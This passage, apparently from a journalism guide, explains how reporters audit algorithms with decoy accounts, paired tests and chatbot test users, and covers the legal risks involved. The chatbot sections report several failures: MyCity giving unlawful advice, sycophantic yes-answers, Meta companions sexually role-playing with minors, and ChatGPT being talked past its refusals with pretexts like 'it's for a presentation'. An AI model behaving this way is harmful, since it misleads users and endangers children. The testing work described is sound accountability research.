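Some scholars object to changing one trait and holding the rest fixed. Vecchione and colleagues cite Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann's argument that being a woman or being Black can't be separated from a person's other traits, because it shapes where people live, study and work. An audit that holds all of these equal measures only a narrow kind of discrimination. The objection fairly limits what a paired test means, but it doesn't invalidate a positive result, because an employer who denies someone an interview over a first name is doing something wrong under any theory of race.

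The test also has to use a decision that people really make. *AgentFairBench* asked models to decide, yes or no, whether to escalate emergency patients. A clinician objected that triage ranks patients by priority and doesn't reject them, so those results deserve less weight.

The software's settings also affect the results. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face recognition, the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon complained that the ACLU had used a confidence threshold of 80 percent, when Amazon recommended 99 percent for public safety. The ACLU replied that 80 percent was the default. The default is the better choice for testing what ordinary customers get, though ideally a tester would report results at both thresholds.

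Bloomberg's test and the later model studies share this weakness because they gave a general-purpose model the testers' instructions, while companies that sell recruiting software add their own instructions and filters. Privacy International tested finished products, which are closer to what applicants face, but it looked at consistency and AI-written CVs, not race.

### Whether reporters may pretend

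A posed-client test usually involves a lie. ProPublica generally forbids its reporters to impersonate anyone, but it placed rental ads on Facebook without having an apartment to rent. It defended the exception by saying that it had no other way to test the ads and had cancelled them at once. Its editor-in-chief, Stephen Engelberg, said the public interest in checking Facebook's promises outweighed the possible harm. He called a fake ad "far less deceptive than a reporter posing as someone else".

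The defence is convincing, mainly because little could go wrong. The test deceived an advertising system for minutes, whereas a reporter who pretends to be a patient's cousin deceives a person who may trust her with something private. Facebook had also invited the question by publicly announcing that the problem was fixed. The defence would be weaker for a test that ran for weeks, or for one that sought information the company would have given if asked.

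The harm to third parties depends on how far the test goes. If ProPublica had left the ads up, someone might have applied for an apartment that didn't exist. A fake résumé wastes a few minutes of an employer's time, but a fake candidate who accepts an interview may take the place of a real one. Vecchione and colleagues note that this is one reason researchers confine themselves to the early stages of hiring. Privacy International reduced the problem by inventing both the jobs and the candidates, so its test applications didn't compete with real ones.

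Language models remove most of these costs. Vohra and Ravikiran sent tens of thousands of applications without wasting a single recruiter's afternoon.

### Volunteers instead of invented people

The Instacart shoppers didn't need to pose as anyone else and used their own names. They never placed an order, so no worker had to collect unwanted groceries. Because their accounts were real, Instacart could have used any data it already had about them, which it wouldn't have had for a newly invented customer.

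This honesty made the data messier, and more than half the submissions were unusable. Some people refused to open an account, and others photographed the wrong size of cereal box or chose a store in the wrong city. The participants came largely from Consumer Reports' members and More Perfect Union's followers, and all of them were comfortable with video calls and screenshots. They don't represent American shoppers, which is a serious problem for estimating how many people pay more but hardly affects the finding that prices vary.

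Volunteers also can't change their race or age for a test. In 2019 the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they had access to the same assets. Other customers posted similar stories, and New York's financial regulator opened an investigation, which eventually cleared Apple. The posts were a good reason to investigate, but they were poor evidence of discrimination because a husband and wife who share every asset can still have separate credit records, so they aren't a matched pair.

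### Records that nobody can invent

Invented applicants also don't work for testing banks' credit decisions. Vohra and Ravikiran could test loan decisions because they typed an entire credit file into the request. A bank instead looks up the applicant's identity with a credit bureau and retrieves years of loans, cards and missed payments reported by other companies. An invented person has no such record, so the bank will probably refuse the application before a reporter can test whether its scoring model treats men and women differently. To create a record, the reporter would have to borrow money under a false identity for years, which is a crime and couldn't be quickly undone.

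Benefit systems are even harder to test with posed users. Rotterdam's fraud model used caseworkers' comments on people the city already knew, and a journalist who filed a false welfare claim would be committing fraud.

Reporters can still use an invented customer to test financial websites that quote a price from details typed into a form, without looking anyone up. They can also ask volunteers with similar credit scores to apply to the same lender. But two people with the same score may have very different debts, and each application can appear on the volunteer's credit record.

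## Decoy accounts on social feeds and test users of chatbots

Reporters use decoy accounts to test how social feeds respond to what a user does. TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) choose what to show an account largely from what it watches, likes and follows. A new account starts with no history and, unlike a ten-year credit record, a reporter can build that history in hours or days by controlling those actions.

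### How a decoy study works

1. Define a persona, such as a 25-year-old who likes cooking, and decide how the account will signal each trait.
2. Create several accounts that start out alike, plus control accounts that lack the trait or interest under test.
3. Write a rule for how the accounts behave, such as "watch cooking videos to the end and skip everything else".
4. Run all the accounts over the same period and record every post they see, including the ones they skip.
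5. Label the posts by topic, ideally without knowing which account saw them.
6. Compare the results with those of the control accounts.

Tests with decoy accounts need control accounts because feeds also change on their own. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested the buttons that are supposed to remove unwanted recommendations. Each automated account first watched 40 videos on one topic, such as the American far right, which raised that topic's share of its homepage, though never above half. The account then repeatedly tried one way of getting rid of the topic, while control accounts only refreshed the page to show how many of the videos would have disappeared anyway. The "Not interested" button worked best, removing 88 percent of the unwanted recommendations on average.

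The rule for how a decoy behaves is harder to choose. For *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), Duskin, Schafer and colleagues ran 20 accounts during the 2022 US midterm elections. The accounts followed other users but never liked or posted anything, because the researchers wanted to isolate the effect of whom an account follows and avoid helping to spread false election claims. Whom an account followed often affected the political slant of its feed more than the algorithm did. A reporter who signals that a decoy is conservative by following conservative politicians should therefore expect a conservative feed, whatever the algorithm does.

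Traits and behaviour are also easy to confuse. If a "boy" account watches gym videos and a "girl" account watches make-up videos, their feeds will differ even if the platform ignores sex. The comparison needs to hold behaviour fixed:

Effect of a trait = average result with the trait − average result without it, for accounts that behave the same way

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 decoy accounts on X in the weeks after the 2024 US election. They wrote 14 personas and had a language model decide, in character, whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Each persona had 80 accounts. Some gave X the persona's own details, and the others gave a different age, gender or location. Averaged over all the personas, changing one of these traits made almost no difference.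 Within single personas, the researchers found about twice as many statistically significant effects as chance would produce. This suggests that X responds to some of these traits, but about half of the significant effects are probably due to chance, and the count can't identify which ones.

### The Wall Street Journal's bots and the BBC's voters

The Wall Street Journal made decoy accounts famous in 2021 by running more than 100 automated accounts on TikTok. Reporters assigned the accounts interests, which the accounts expressed only through actions such as lingering on a post or rewatching a video, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Guide to Investigating Social Media Algorithms*. Watch time alone was a strong signal to TikTok of what an account liked. One account lingered on sad videos, and after about 36 minutes of viewing, 93 percent of the videos TikTok showed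 it were about sadness or depression. TikTok objected that real people have more varied interests than the bots did.

The BBC's disinformation reporter, Marianna Spring, ran her decoy accounts by hand. For the 2022 US midterms, she invented five American voters with help from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, and gave each one a phone and accounts on five platforms. *A BBC reporter created 5 fake American identities on social media* (Bauder, 2022) describes Larry, a retired insurance broker and Trump supporter in Alabama, and Emma, a liberal graphic designer in New York. Britney, a populist conservative from Texas, received false claims that Donald Trump had won in 2020. Gabriela, a mother in Miami with little interest in politics, was much more likely to see Republican-aligned material than Democratic-aligned material.

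Samuel Woolley, a propaganda researcher at the University of Texas, called the project "pretty limited in its rigor". The invented voters had no friends and wrote no comments, though platforms use both friendships and comments to choose posts. The project also had only one voter of each type, so Gabriela's feed shows what one such account received, and a second account of the same type might have received different posts. The project was better at showing viewers what these feeds could look like than at measuring how the platforms treat different voters.

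### A British feed that leans right

In November 2025 Sky News published a larger test of X. Its reporters created nine accounts to imitate left-leaning, right-leaning and politically neutral British users, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *X's Right-Wing Bias in UK, Tigray's Illicit Gold Rush*. Over two weeks, they collected 90,000 posts by 22,000 authors from the accounts' "For You" feeds, which X's algorithm fills. Working with academics, they used a specially trained language model to classify the politics of nearly 6,000 of the authors. More than 60 percent of the political posts came from right-wing authors. The neutral accounts saw twice as much right-wing content as left-wing content.

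That is good evidence of what a new British user might see, but weaker evidence that the algorithm favours the right, because the feed would look much the same if right-wing users wrote most of the political posts on X. Journalists could separate these explanations by comparing the "For You" feed with X's "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order.

Morosini and colleagues made that comparison and found that the algorithm increased the share of right-leaning posts but did not significantly increase the share of left-leaning ones. Duskin and colleagues had found a small shift to the right in 2022, before most of Elon Musk's changes to the platform. A 2023 experiment with real American users had a similar result. Bocconi University reports that the researchers compared more than 260,000 posts under both settings, and that the algorithm favoured conservative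 content and demoted traditional news media. Timothy Graham of Queensland University of Technology puts the increase in the right-leaning share at 2.9 percentage points.

These results support Sky's suspicion about the direction of the bias, but 2.9 points is far too little to turn a balanced feed into one with twice as many right-wing posts as left-wing ones. Most of the imbalance Sky found may have come from who posts on X, or the algorithm may have changed between 2023 and 2025. British politics may also differ from American politics on the platform.

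Decoys are even less useful for showing intent. Prospect cites analysis by Sky News and the Oxford Internet Institute in which X heavily over-represented posts by Rupert Lowe, a British politician whom Musk has endorsed. Many people have speculated that Musk adjusted the algorithm for him, but an algorithm that rewards popularity could produce the same result without that change, because Lowe's posts were already popular in some right-wing circles.

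### Young voters and thirteen-year-olds

Before Sweden's election in September 2026, reporters from Swedish Radio's youth news programme, P3 Nyheter, spent months posing as young voters on TikTok and Instagram. Scoop's *Veckans gräv 40* (2026), a podcast about investigative journalism, describes eight invented profiles the reporters ran from three places in Sweden, sometimes for several hours a day. They used their own AI tool to help analyse more than 10,000 posts. Within minutes, TikTok showed the profiles Nazi content and videos that glorified violence, although none had looked for political content. The reporters also found that boys saw far more political content than girls.

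Campaign groups run similar tests with accounts set to a child's age. For *The Looks Trap*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) created six TikTok accounts posing as 13-year-old boys in the United States, Britain and Ireland. The accounts paused on and liked videos about appearance, fitness and muscle building. *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos...* (Faisal, 2026) reports that self-harm content appeared within five minutes and harmful "looksmaxxing" videos, about improving one's looks by sometimes extreme means, within eight. The researchers analysed 6,781 posts from two hours of scrolling.

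If each account scrolled for two hours, it went through a post about every six seconds. At that speed, any pause is a strong signal, so the accounts probably made their interest much clearer to TikTok than a boy who watches a bit of everything would. The test still shows that TikTok recommended harmful videos to accounts it had reason to treat as children's, but the five and eight minutes are a poor guide to how soon an ordinary 13-year-old would see such videos.

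### Counting accounts instead of posts

Sky's sample of 90,000 posts came from only nine accounts. Posts in one feed are not independent, because an account that happens to like one early post may then be shown hundreds of similar ones. The reliability of a comparison between types of user therefore depends mainly on the number of accounts.

A small study can still detect a difference between groups. Suppose it uses four boys' profiles and four girls' profiles, and every boy sees more politics than any girl. If sex made no difference, this would happen by chance only once in 70 times, because there are 70 ways to choose four profiles out of eight. With three boys and three girls, it would happen once in 20 times. With one of each, as in a comparison of two of the BBC's voters, the boy would see more politics half the time.

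Chance matters a lot on TikTok. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran pairs of accounts with the same settings and behaviour at the same time. They compared the videos' hashtags, the topic labels that creators add, by dividing the number of hashtags two videos shared by the total number of different hashtags across the two videos. The average similarity between the paired feeds was only 10 percent, compared with 35 percent in an earlier study. A reporter who finds little overlap between a boy's feed and a girl's feed therefore needs to check how much two boys' feeds overlap.

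The choice of measure can also make a difference between the same feeds look large or small. Accounts in different countries shared about a tenth as many hashtags with each other as American accounts did among themselves. But when two videos counted as similar if they had any hashtag in common, the similarity was about 65 percent across countries and 80 to 90 percent among the American accounts. A reporter should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results.

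### Websites, phones and old findings

Most automated TikTok audits have used the website because it's easier for a program to operate. Mosnar's team later used European data protection law to request the data TikTok held on their accounts. The viewing histories were almost complete, but most of the accounts' likes and follows were missing. Ordinary accounts used only on the website had the same gap, while likes and follows made in the phone app appeared as expected. An audit that uses the website to test the effect of liking a video may therefore be testing an action that TikTok ignores.

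*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes a newer method for auditing the TikTok phone app. Spring and the Swedish reporters used phones, which was slower but closer to what real users do.

Findings also go out of date. The earlier study had found that following a creator affected recommendations most. Three years later, Mosnar and colleagues found that watching time mattered more. They couldn't tell how much of the difference came from changes at TikTok and how much from changes in method, partly because previous researchers had published incomplete code. Repeating the old tests took about nine person-months. Newsrooms should publish their code and the list of videos their accounts saw, so that others can repeat the tests after the platform changes.

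### People with more than one interest

TikTok's objection to the Journal's bots applies to most decoys. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising and profiling on TikTok that used accounts posing as minors and adults, acknowledges that each account had a single interest, while real adolescents have several that overlap. Its accounts were also new, and platforms adjust recommendations as they learn about a user. A decoy that watches every video about dieting and skips everything else shows how the algorithm treats an extreme user. Such users may be the ones in most danger, but they aren't typical.

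*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used viewing histories from 125 Americans, plus others from people who watched far-right videos. For each person, four automated accounts first watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the history, while the other three followed simple rules, such as always choosing the top recommendation.

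The accounts that followed the recommendations ended up with less partisan videos, on average, than the one that copied the person. The difference was largest for people who watched the most far-right content. An ordinary decoy study that built up a far-right history could easily have recorded that YouTube recommended more far-right videos and blamed the algorithm, without knowing that a real person with that history would have watched even more of them.

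The study doesn't clear YouTube completely. The real viewers had chosen their videos on a site full of recommendations, which had partly shaped their choices. The study covers only viewing on desktop computers after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. It also provides no evidence about TikTok, where the next video starts without the user choosing it from a list.

In the same research, about 1.1 percent of 24,871 viewing histories consisted mostly of far-right content, and only 17, fewer than one in a thousand, belonged to the heaviest group. A decoy that watches only far-right content may accurately show what happens to those few people.

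### Feeds from real users

To find out how many people see something, researchers need data from real users. European law lets people download their own records from a platform, and some donate them to researchers. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) compared records from 347 TikTok users, covering 9.2 million video views, with data from five bots. The study counted a video as personalised if it was connected to something the user had done or watched earlier, for example by sharing a hashtag with a video the user had liked. By this measure, TikTok used people's known interests to choose 30 to 50 percent of their first thousand videos. That is far lower than the 93 percent for the Journal's bot, though the two figures measure different things.

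Donated records show what happened but not why. Somebody who likes football videos during a World Cup and then sees more football might have seen it anyway. Researchers can't have the same person start over and skip those videos, as they could with a decoy. Donors also choose to take part, and people with something embarrassing in their history may prefer not to.

A reporter can learn a lot from a few donors when the story is about them. Malick Gai of Documented, a New York newsroom that covers immigrants, collected TikTok histories from five Senegalese migrants who relied on the app for information in their own language. The network's guide says they had watched many misleading videos about immigration, including some with wrong instructions for filling in an asylum application. Five people can't represent all Senegalese migrants, but their histories showed what real people had watched before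 making decisions about their cases.

With a panel, journalists collect data as it appears on users' screens. The Markup recruited 1,200 people who agreed to let it study what Facebook and YouTube showed them in their web browsers. In *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2017), Bodo, Helberger and colleagues had argued for this kind of monitoring because a personalised feed, unlike a newspaper's front page, is private. A large panel also makes it possible to compare groups of users. A study of 715 American X users, described in 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026), found that the algorithm promoted posts that provoke anger and that the effect was stronger for self-described Democrats.

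In *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra (2023) combined real users' histories with fixed actions. They asked 99 people to install a browser extension that made the same 88 searches about the 2020 US election and opened the same 45 videos for everyone. It then followed YouTube's automatic recommendations for five videos. The extension did the same in a private window with no history, as a control. Search results barely differed between the windows, but recommendations differed a lot. Videos that supported false claims of election fraud still led to a small number of similar videos.

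Decoy accounts have no opinions, so only real users can show whether a feed changes anyone's mind. In the 2023 experiment on X, people who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative views on some policies and current events. They also followed more accounts run by conservative activists, whose posts stayed in their feeds after the algorithm was off.

### A city chatbot that recommended breaking the law

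A chatbot is easier to test than a feed because the reporter can just ask it a question. In October 2023, New York City launched the MyCity chatbot, which used Microsoft's AI software to answer questions from business owners. The Markup's reporters asked it questions a shopkeeper or landlord might ask, and published the results in March 2024. The bot said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords didn't have to accept tenants with housing vouchers. All three answers were wrong under New York law, though the voucher rule has a narrow exception for some small buildings where the landlord lives.

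The reporters didn't need a control account for these findings. They could check the bot's answers against the law, so they didn't have to decide what counted as harmful or extreme. The answers also came from the city itself, which had offered the bot as a source of official information but warned users that some answers might be incorrect.

The bot once correctly told a reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten members of The Markup's staff then asked the same question separately, all ten got the wrong answer. If the bot had been right a quarter of the time, the chance of ten wrong answers in a row would have been only about 6 percent (0.75 to the power of 10), so the wrong answer was very probably the usual one. But a city official who asked once could have received the correct answer and believed that nothing was wrong.

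### How many times to ask

Chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. If a share p of answers is wrong, the chance of getting at least one wrong answer in n separate conversations is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A bot that is wrong 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of producing at least one wrong answer in 100 conversations, so reporters who publish such an answer should also say how many conversations they ran. A hundred correct answers in a row don't prove that a bot is safe, because a bot that is wrong 3 percent of the time would produce such a run about once in 20 attempts.

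Testers should start a new conversation for each attempt, since a chatbot's earlier replies affect its later ones. Some chatbots also use information from previous conversations, so testers may need to turn that feature off or use a new account.

The wording of a test question can also affect the answer. The Washington Post analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had made public and found that the chatbot began with some form of "yes" nearly ten times as often as "no", according to the network's summary. A question such as "Can I take a cut of my workers' tips?" may therefore invite the wrong answer. Reporters can check by also asking "Is it illegal to take a cut of my workers' tips?" If the bot says yes to both, it is probably agreeing with whatever the user seems to want. This tendency doesn't explain all of MyCity's mistakes, because its wrong answer about vouchers was a "no".

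A company can also change a chatbot without renaming it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. Tests run that week could have produced results that nobody could reproduce a week later. Reporters should at least save the date, the model's name and the full conversation. When they retest after publication, they also need some new questions, because an operator can correct the published answers without fixing the underlying problem.

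### Posing as a teenager

Journalists who pose as teenagers to test chatbots mostly look for conversations that a company says it prevents. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported on hundreds of test conversations with Meta's AI companions, some from accounts registered to minors. Some bots engaged in sexual role-play with test users who said they were underage. Meta called the tests "manufactured" and estimated that sexual content made up 0.02 percent of its AI's responses to users under 18 over 30 days.

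Both accounts could be accurate. The Journal showed that the safeguards could fail, while Meta estimated how often they did. If teenagers received ten million responses in a month, a rate of 0.02 percent would mean about 2,000 sexual ones. Meta's estimate also depends on how it defined sexual content and how well it could detect it, which outsiders couldn't check.

In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published a test of ChatGPT in which researchers posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. ChatGPT usually gave warnings, but also explained how to get drunk and how to hide an eating disorder. When it refused, the researchers could often get an answer by saying it was for a presentation or a friend. CCDH also collected 1,200 responses to 60 prompts and judged more than half of them harmful.

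That share is weak evidence about teenagers' ordinary conversations, because it depends on the prompts, and CCDH chose prompts that would reveal problems. It is more useful for comparing chatbots, or versions of the same chatbot, on the same prompts. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September, so the August results may no longer reflect the responses teenagers get.

A test that uses teenagers' accounts also needs adults' accounts as a control. If an adult's account and a child's account get the same answer, the chatbot is not adjusting its answer for age. If only the child's account gets a refusal, the safeguard works at least some of the time. The tester should report what indicated the user's age, because a birth date in the account settings and the words "I'm 13" in a message test different safeguards.

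### What a single transcript proves

One genuine transcript proves that a chatbot can give a particular answer. If the company promised that it never would, the transcript disproves the promise, just as one approved housing ad showed that Facebook's filter could fail. The transcript has to be complete, because a shocking reply means much less if the tester spent two hours persuading the chatbot to play a villain, and a screenshot of the last two messages wouldn't show that.

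A test user's transcript can't show how many people have received the same answer. Reporters need real users' conversations to find that out, and these are harder to get than feeds because people tell chatbots very private things. The Washington Post collected chats, mostly in English, that users had chosen to share by public link. More than one in ten concerned emotional or existential questions. Private chats may well include more of these, or more embarrassing ones.

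Reporters can also request public records about a chatbot run by a public body. New York City ran MyCity, so a reporter could request its error reports, test results and anonymised conversation logs under the state's records law. Those records could show whether any real landlord had asked about vouchers and what the bot had replied.

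## When platforms block testing

Most decoy accounts break the rules of the platform they run on. Facebook requires people to use their everyday name and open only one personal account, and X forbids collecting its posts automatically without written consent. A platform can enforce such rules by removing accounts or suing the people behind them. It can also shut down the data tools that reporters might use instead, or recognise testers and show them something ordinary customers don't see.

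### Two studies that Facebook stopped

Facebook publishes a library of the political ads it runs. In 2020 this library left out ads that Facebook had failed to recognise as political, and it didn't show how advertisers had chosen their audiences. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, computer scientists at New York University, asked volunteers to install Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the ads each volunteer saw and Facebook's explanation of why that person was seeing them. The researchers ran a public website, the Ad Observatory, where local reporters could look up who was paying to reach voters in their state.

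Facebook told Edelson and McCoy to stop in October 2020, a few weeks before the presidential election, and disabled their accounts on 3 August 2021. Their volunteers were real people looking at their own feeds, not decoys, but the extension broke Facebook's rule against automated collection. Losing the accounts also cut them off from Facebook's official data tools, which they used for other work on misinformation.

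AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decisions, had a similar extension for Instagram. In an early test with 26 volunteers, it compared the posts from 37 accounts with the ones that appeared in the volunteers' feeds. Pictures of bare-chested men, or of women in bikinis or underwear, made up 21 percent of the posts but 30 percent of those in the feeds. The sample was small, but by 2021 about 1,500 people had joined.

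In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that its study broke Instagram's terms, and mentioned "more formal engagement" if they couldn't resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch, a small organisation, took this to mean a lawsuit. It ended the study in July and deleted the data, though no court had ruled on whether the study was legal. Facebook denied threatening to sue, but *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) calls it a threat. Oliver Marsh now leads AlgorithmWatch's technical research.

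### Privacy and fraud

Facebook defended both actions on privacy grounds, and it had good reason to worry. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, about 270,000 people installed a personality quiz built by an academic. The quiz also collected data about their Facebook friends, affecting up to 87 million people in all, and a political consultancy obtained the data. A platform therefore can't assume that someone who describes a project as research will protect people's data.

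This argument was weak in Ad Observer's case. Facebook said that the extension collected information about users who had never agreed to it, but the news site Protocol reported that these users were advertisers, whose names already appeared on the ads. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the extension's code and found that it didn't collect personal posts or information about friends. Facebook also said it had acted in line with its 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. Two days after the ban, the commission's acting head of consumer protection, Samuel Levine, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research.

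The argument is stronger against a tool that copies an entire feed, because a feed may include posts that friends meant for a small group. Someone who deletes a post also can't delete the copy in a newsroom's database, or even know that it is there. Researchers can reduce both risks by discarding private posts as they arrive and publishing only totals.

A platform that sells its data has a harder time arguing that the data are too private for researchers. Marsh and Seiling point out that the access X offered researchers was equivalent to a package anyone could buy for $5,000 a month. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) conclude in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that such data can't plausibly be too sensitive for researchers X has vetted. That seems right for the data in the package, though it doesn't settle what a researcher may do with other information, such as posts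 collected from a logged-in feed.

Platforms also ban fake accounts because criminals use them. A reporter's decoy that joins twelve groups in an afternoon may look just like a scammer's account. Registering decoys with the platform could prevent mistaken bans, but it would ruin the test because the platform would know which accounts to watch. A regulator or university could instead keep a sealed list of decoys and open it only if the platform removed an account.

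If a study continues after a platform removes some of its accounts, the removals also affect its results. Suppose a newsroom starts with 20 accounts posing as recent immigrants and 20 posing as long-term residents, and the platform's fraud filter removes 12 of the first group and 2 of the second. The eight remaining immigrant accounts are the ones that looked least suspicious, so their feeds may not represent what the other 12 would have seen. Reporters should publish how many accounts they lost in each group.

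### CrowdTangle and its replacement

Reporters who wanted to avoid scraping could once use CrowdTangle, a tool that Facebook bought in 2016. It let them search posts by public pages and groups and see how many likes, comments and shares each had received. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose used it for a daily list of the ten best-performing link posts by American pages, which conservative commentators often dominated. Facebook objected that these posts weren't necessarily the ones most people saw. That was a fair point, but CrowdTangle didn't show how many people had seen a post, so outsiders couldn't rank posts by views.

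Facebook's parent company, Meta, closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, does include view counts, but only researchers at academic and non-profit institutions can apply for access, which excludes most newsrooms.

Even people with access to the platforms' research tools see less than users do. During the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, Bekavac and Palmieri used decoy accounts to record every post that Instagram's Explore page and TikTok's main feed showed them. They then searched for the same posts in the companies' research tools. Meta's tool includes only accounts above a certain number of followers, which alone excluded 49 percent of the Instagram posts. On TikTok, between 18 and 23 percent of the posts had become unavailable within weeks, often because they broke the platform's rules.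 The rate was roughly twice as high for political posts.

A video that spreads a false claim to millions of people and then disappears is the kind a reporter would want to investigate, but it's less likely than a harmless video to remain in the archive. A study that relied on the archive alone would therefore tend to understate the amount of harmful content on the platform.

The tools also omit much of the information about each post. TikTok sends a browser 186 pieces of information about a video and gives researchers 32. Many of the missing fields show what the platform did with a post, such as whether it reduced the post's reach or labelled it as AI-generated. A researcher can use the remaining data to study what people posted, but is much less likely to find out why the algorithm promoted it. Bekavac and Palmieri discovered these gaps only because they had collected the posts themselves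 with decoys, so researchers still need independent tests even when a platform offers an official tool.

### X against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

X went further than Facebook and sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group that tested TikTok and ChatGPT with invented teenagers. CCDH had published several reports on hate speech and misinformation on X, using automated scraping to collect posts. X also accused it of using another non-profit's login to see data held by Brandwatch, a company that analyses social media.

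X sued CCDH in July 2023, claiming that the reports had driven away advertisers and cost it "tens of millions of dollars". It accused CCDH of breach of contract, for violating X's terms of service, and of violating the federal computer-misuse statute. X didn't sue for defamation, which would have made the accuracy of the reports an issue in the case.

Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). He relied partly on a California law against lawsuits that aim to silence people on matters of public interest. The contract claim also had a more technical problem because X wanted compensation for what advertisers did after reading the reports, not for any damage the scraping had done. The Knight First Amendment Institute had argued in a brief to the court that companies shouldn't be able to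 use contract claims to recover losses caused by criticism.

Gurakar, writing with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that joined the brief, called the ruling a win for transparency and said that journalists have a right to criticise platforms without facing retaliatory lawsuits. But the ruling doesn't make scraping lawful in general. If X had shown that the scraping overloaded its servers, and had asked only for the cost of repairing them, Breyer's main objection would have been much weaker.

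X appealed, arguing that the case concerns data security and not speech, according to MediaPost's *Musk Battles Hate Speech Researchers*. The latest reported step is a hearing before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* describes the judges as sceptical. One questioned the damages X claimed for breach of contract, and another doubted that the non-profits could be liable for publishing true information. The dismissal stands for now, but the court could still reverse it, since judges' questions don't reliably predict their rulings.

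### What American computer-misuse law forbids

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorised access. The act covers practically every computer connected to the internet. A company can also sue under it if it has suffered enough loss, usually at least $5,000 within a year.

For years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms counted as unauthorised access under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. If it did, a reporter who gave a false name on a housing site might be committing a federal crime. In 2016 Christian Sandvig, who had published a typology of audits in 2014, challenged the act in court with several other researchers and the publisher of The Intercept. By the time the court ruled, the case had narrowed to a plan by two computer scientists, Alan Mislove and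 Christo Wilson, to test recruitment websites for discrimination by creating fictitious job seekers and employers.

In *Sandvig v. Barr*, decided in March 2020, a federal judge in Washington concluded that the researchers' plan wouldn't be a crime. Consumer websites write their own terms, often at great length, and change them whenever they like, so treating each breach as unauthorised access would let private companies decide what is criminal. Because the researchers faced no prosecution under this reading, the judge dismissed their case without deciding whether the Constitution protects such tests. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling.

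The Supreme Court took a similar approach a year later in *Van Buren v. United States*, a case unrelated to research. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to search a licence-plate database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The court ruled six to three that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access. Under its reading, a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as a closed folder, and not by using parts that are open to them for a forbidden purpose.

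That helps testers who look only at what any user can see. But the court left open whether a contract or policy can make part of a computer off limits, or whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can do that. A platform could still argue that its terms put the whole service off limits to fake accounts.

In 2022 the Ninth Circuit applied *Van Buren* to scraping in a dispute between the professional network LinkedIn and the data company hiQ. It found that collecting public profiles probably doesn't violate the act, because there is no access restriction to bypass. Collecting pages behind a login is riskier, especially after a warning. In 2016 the same court ruled against Power Ventures, a company that kept using Facebook members' accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the members had given permission.

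A Justice Department policy of May 2022 has since narrowed federal prosecutors' use of the act. It lists fictional accounts on hiring, housing and rental websites as an example of conduct that shouldn't lead to charges by itself. But the department can withdraw the policy, and the policy doesn't bind companies that sue.

### Why a contract claim survives

*Sandvig* and *Van Buren* concern a criminal statute, and neither decides whether a platform can enforce its terms as a contract. Someone who opens an account agrees to those terms. If they prohibit false names and she uses one, she may have broken a contract even though she has committed no computer crime. The platform still has to prove that the contract was valid, that she broke it and, if it wants compensation, that the breach caused a loss the law recognises.

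hiQ shows how the two questions can have different answers. Months after its success in the appeals court, a trial judge found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and through contractors who used fake profiles. The company agreed to a judgment of $500,000 against it.

| What the tester does | Computer-misuse claim | Contract claim |
|---|---|---|
| Collects public pages without logging in | Probably fails | Often weak, because the tester may never have accepted the terms |
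| Opens a decoy account and views what any user can | Fails under *Sandvig*, but other courts may disagree | Possible |
| Continues after the platform has banned her | Much riskier | Possible |
| Gets into private pages with a stolen password | Likely to succeed | Possible |

In January 2024, a judge applied the reasoning in the first row when he found that Meta's terms didn't prohibit the data company Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out. X lost a case against Bright Data that May, partly because of copyright law, according to Techdirt's *Musk's ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024). Users own the posts they write, and the judge objected to X using contract law to control copying that federal copyright law leaves to others. This reasoning may not help a reporter who breaks a rule against fake names, since that rule has nothing to do with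 copying.

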